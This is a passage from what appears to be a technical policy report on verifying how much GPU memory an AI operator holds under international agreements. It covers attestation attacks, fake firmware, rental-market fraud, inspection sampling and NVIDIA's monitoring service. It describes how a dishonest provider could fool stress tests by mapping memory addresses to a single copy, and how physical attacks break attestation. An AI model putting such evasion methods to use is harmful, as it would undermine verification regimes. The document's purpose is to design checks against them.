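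Largely the same researchers later reported another way to create duplicate addresses, which requires physical access to the motherboard. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* classifies this method as out of scope, and the company does not plan to release a fix.

#### TEE.fail and physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the memory encryption that protects confidential virtual machines on recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the server. NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on these virtual machines, and SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying their attack "also breaks GPU attestation".

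Neither AMD nor Intel treated this as a flaw it had to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations because AMD's protections do not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps to the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Gu and colleagues describe a similar limit for NVIDIA, whose security model excludes opening the GPU's package to tap the connection between the processor and its HBM. NVIDIA considers such an attack impractical, so it does not encrypt the HBM while the GPU is running.

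These exclusions are more reasonable for cloud customers than for inspectors. A small provider that wants to charge a little more for its GPUs is unlikely to carry out a sophisticated hardware attack, but an operator trying to evade an international agreement may have years of physical access and a government's help. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that hardware used to enforce AI rules will need strong protection against tampering, potentially by states. With such an operator, attestation is much more convincing if inspectors can seal the machines or watch who has access to them.

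### False descriptions in shops and rental markets

The best-known cases of false memory figures involve cheap consumer graphics cards. Sellers have changed the firmware on old cards to make them appear to be newer models, and sold them as such. In 2018, the hardware site TechPowerUp added a warning for many of these fakes to GPU-Z, its free identification program. GPU-Z puts "[FAKE]" in front of a newer product name when it detects certain old processors in the card.

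Buyers have also described cards that report several gigabytes of memory but crash or show corrupted images when a game tries to use it. These accounts are anecdotal, and a genuine but faulty card can behave the same way. Still, they are consistent with false firmware, which can change the capacity a card reports but not how much data it can store.

Cards can also have more memory than their model name suggests. Workshops in China have modified the RTX 4090, a consumer card that NVIDIA sells with 24 GB, to hold 48 GB. An inspector who relied on the official specification would miss half the memory. This is possible because the memory chips are soldered onto the circuit board. Replacing the HBM in a data-centre accelerator would be far harder, since it is bonded inside the same package as the processor.

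Online rental markets create another opportunity for fraud because the customer never sees the card. io.net, a network that rents out GPUs belonging to many owners, offered rewards to people who connected their hardware. In April 2024, it acknowledged that people had registered fake GPUs and that attackers had altered the descriptions of devices on its network. It responded with computational tests meant to identify the fakes. The case shows that people make false hardware declarations when they can profit from them, but it mainly involved GPUs that did not exist, rather than real GPUs with less memory than advertised.

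#### What stress tests check

Rental markets commonly test machines before recommending them to customers. Vast.ai, for example, uses automated tests to decide which machines to mark as verified. These tests are mainly meant to check that a machine is reliable and performs as expected, but they can also expose some false descriptions.

The open-source program gpu-burn, a widely used stress test, takes up about 90 percent of a GPU's free memory by default. It repeatedly multiplies the same two matrices, stores each result in a different place and checks that the results match. On a card with false firmware but otherwise normal software, this would probably cause errors or a crash when the program tried to use memory that the card lacked.

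However, gpu-burn was designed to find faulty hardware, and a dishonest provider could get around it. Correct results are all identical, so the provider's software could store one copy and map all the other addresses to it. Every comparison would then succeed with a fraction of the declared memory. Duplicate addresses like those BadRAM creates would also be hard to detect this way, because overwriting a result with an identical one changes nothing.

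A tenant could fix this weakness by filling the memory with incompressible data and issuing timed challenges. No rental market appears to publish a test that does both, even though a few minutes of testing would cost little compared with a month's rent.

### Purchase records and serial numbers

Establishing a maximum for the operator's total memory is harder, because the operator may want to hide some of it. The verifier can start with sales and shipment records, which are the cheapest evidence to obtain. An invoice for 1,000 H100s with 80 GB each gives a total of 80,000 GB, and the verifier can compare the invoice with the manufacturer's and shipping company's records.

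A few companies could realistically provide records for most of the world's accelerators, because the AI chip industry is so concentrated. O'Gara and colleagues note that TSMC dominates chip manufacturing and NVIDIA dominates design. But they also cite evidence of large-scale diversion of AI chips to countries covered by export controls. Records of the original sale provide little information about chips that have changed hands since, and an operator can leave chips it bought through an intermediary out of its declaration.

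Serial numbers connect these records to particular devices. An inspector can read the number on a card's label and ask the manufacturer what it built under that number. At one minute per card, one inspector would need about 167 hours to read the labels on 10,000 cards, plus the time to open the servers. Software can collect the numbers much faster, but the operator may have altered the software. The operator can also move labels from one card to another.

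The identifier in a signed attestation report is much harder to fake than a label or an ordinary software reading. If the manufacturer kept a list of identifiers and memory sizes, a verifier could look up the maximum memory of each GPU without touching it. For HBM, the factory figure should remain valid for the life of the chip, unless repairs reduce the capacity. This would probably be the most practical check for NVIDIA's recent accelerators if the verifier trusted the company. A government that suspected NVIDIA of helping the operator, or an inspector dealing with a domestic manufacturer under the operator's influence, would also want physical evidence.

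People who bought, installed or maintained the hardware may also know its true capacity. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews to find violations of AI agreements. Neither requires new technology, and whistleblower programmes could start with relatively little preparation. How well either worked would depend on how many people knew about the deception and whether they were loyal to the operator. Understating the memory of a whole data centre might involve purchasing staff, technicians and the engineers who run the models, while only a few people might know about a handful of unusual cards.

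### Counting the memory stacks

An inspector can also look at the memory directly. On an H100, removing the heat sink exposes the processor and the HBM stacks beside it. Counting the stacks gives a rough estimate of capacity, and the inspector can compare the package with a reference sample. The operator has to take the server out of service for this, and careless work could damage an expensive card.

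The number of stacks is not enough by itself, because stacks hold different amounts of data:

| Accelerator | Working stacks | Capacity per stack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | 5 | 8 GB | 40 GB |
| A100, 80 GB | 5 | 16 GB | 80 GB |
| H100, 80 GB | 5 | 16 GB | 80 GB |
| H100, 96 GB | 6 | 16 GB | 96 GB |
| H200, 141 GB | 6 | 24 GB | 144 GB, of which 141 GB is available |
| B200 | 8 | 24 GB | 192 GB |

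Both versions of the A100 have five working memory stacks, so counting them cannot distinguish the 40 GB version from the 80 GB version. The H100's package has space for six stacks, but the 80 GB version uses only five. The remaining space may contain a block that looks like memory but stores nothing. An inspector who counted six blocks could conclude that a correctly declared 80 GB card has 96 GB.

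X-ray imaging could show how many layers of memory are in each stack without destroying the chip. The inspector would need suitable equipment at the data centre or permission to take the cards away. Layers can also differ in how much data they store, so an accurate count might leave more than one possible capacity. A laboratory could determine which is correct by cutting open a stack and comparing its layers with those of a known product.

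Destructive inspection is expensive, but a small sample can be enough to detect widespread cheating. Suppose some of the 10,000 accelerators in a data centre have more memory than declared. If inspectors choose accelerators at random, the sampling formula for memory challenges also works here. The table gives the resulting sample size for a 95 percent chance of detection. It assumes that each accelerator costs $30,000, that inspection destroys it, and that the misdeclared ones are 96 GB cards declared as 80 GB.

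| Falsely declared accelerators | Total hidden memory | Sample needed | Cost of destroyed accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 GB | 299 | $9.0 million |
| 10% | 16,000 GB | 29 | $870,000 |
| 50% | 80,000 GB | 5 | $150,000 |

An operator who wants a lot of hidden memory has to spread it across many accelerators, which makes it easier to find. Finding a small number of cards with falsely declared memory costs much more, but those cards also provide less hidden memory. Inspectors could reduce the cost by examining a large sample without damaging the cards, then cutting open only the few that look unusual.

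The calculation works only if the inspectors choose the sample themselves and nobody can swap the cards before the inspection. It also covers only the accelerators they know about. Opening chips from a declared data centre would not reveal undeclared accelerators, or extra host memory in the declared servers. The inspectors would have to check the servers' memory modules separately, which is easier because technicians can remove them without damage.

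### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

Telemetry can provide a continuing record, whereas an inspection shows what was present on a particular day. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is a free service that monitors GPUs through a program on each server. NVIDIA first described it as optional software that customers would install themselves. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that, on 30 November 2026, the company said it would require the service for non-US neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs).

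The requirement is meant to help prevent smuggling. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers verify their products' identity and location for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. NVIDIA also plans to keep checking hardware at customers' sites after delivery. It has not said when the new requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse.

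The monitoring program measures memory, among other things, according to its documentation (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes an inventory with details of each machine's GPUs, which customers can download as a spreadsheet. The service keeps data for 365 days by default. An auditor could compare these records with purchase documents and look for unexplained changes.

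The attestation result deserves more trust than the memory reading, which comes from monitoring software on the operator's server. The software is open source, so auditors can check what it is supposed to do, but the operator could run an altered copy or supply it with false readings. The GPU itself signs the attestation evidence, and NVIDIA's service checks it daily or on request. However, as with ordinary attestation, that evidence does not include a memory figure.

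NVIDIA supports attestation through Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Hopper GPUs can appear in the inventory but do not get the signed check. This gap matters for verifying capacity because Hopper cards come in many memory sizes.

The service also monitors only the machines on which someone has installed the program. An operator could enrol its declared GPUs and leave others out. NVIDIA could detect the gap by comparing the enrolled identifiers with its sales records, but the operator might say that the missing GPUs were in storage or had been resold, and someone would then have to check in person.

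NVIDIA's involvement could help an American regulator, since the company knows its products and already has a relationship with the customers. But a rival government might object to sending an American company a continuous record of its data centres. Even an operator with nothing to hide might prefer occasional inspections, which reveal less about how it uses its machines.

### A monitor beneath the HBM

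Petrie proposes a monitoring chip beneath the HBM that would not rely on the operator's software or the accelerator's main processor. It is designed mainly to check what work an accelerator has done, for instance by signing records of GPU instructions or verifying randomly chosen parts of a declared workload.

Measuring capacity would be simpler. A monitor with direct access to a memory stack could write different data to every location, read it back and sign the total. Adding the totals across stacks would give the accelerator's working capacity. Unlike a remote challenge, this could set a maximum as well as a minimum, because the operator could not hide part of a stack from its monitor. An inspector would still need to confirm that every stack had a monitor, since memory without one would not be counted.

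Several manufacturers could use the same monitor because HBM follows a common industry standard. The monitor would also be difficult to remove or alter because it would be inside the package. The parties would still have to trust the companies that made and assembled it, unless they could compare the finished chip with its published design.

Inspectors could check the monitors by taking samples apart and scanning their circuits, but Baker and colleagues list this kind of check as an open research problem. A simple monitor should be easier to check than a whole GPU, but manufacturers would have to agree to include it and redesign their products around it. It could not be added to accelerators already in data centres, because their HBM is sealed in the package. For those accelerators, verifiers would have to combine memory challenges with the manufacturer's records and physical samples.
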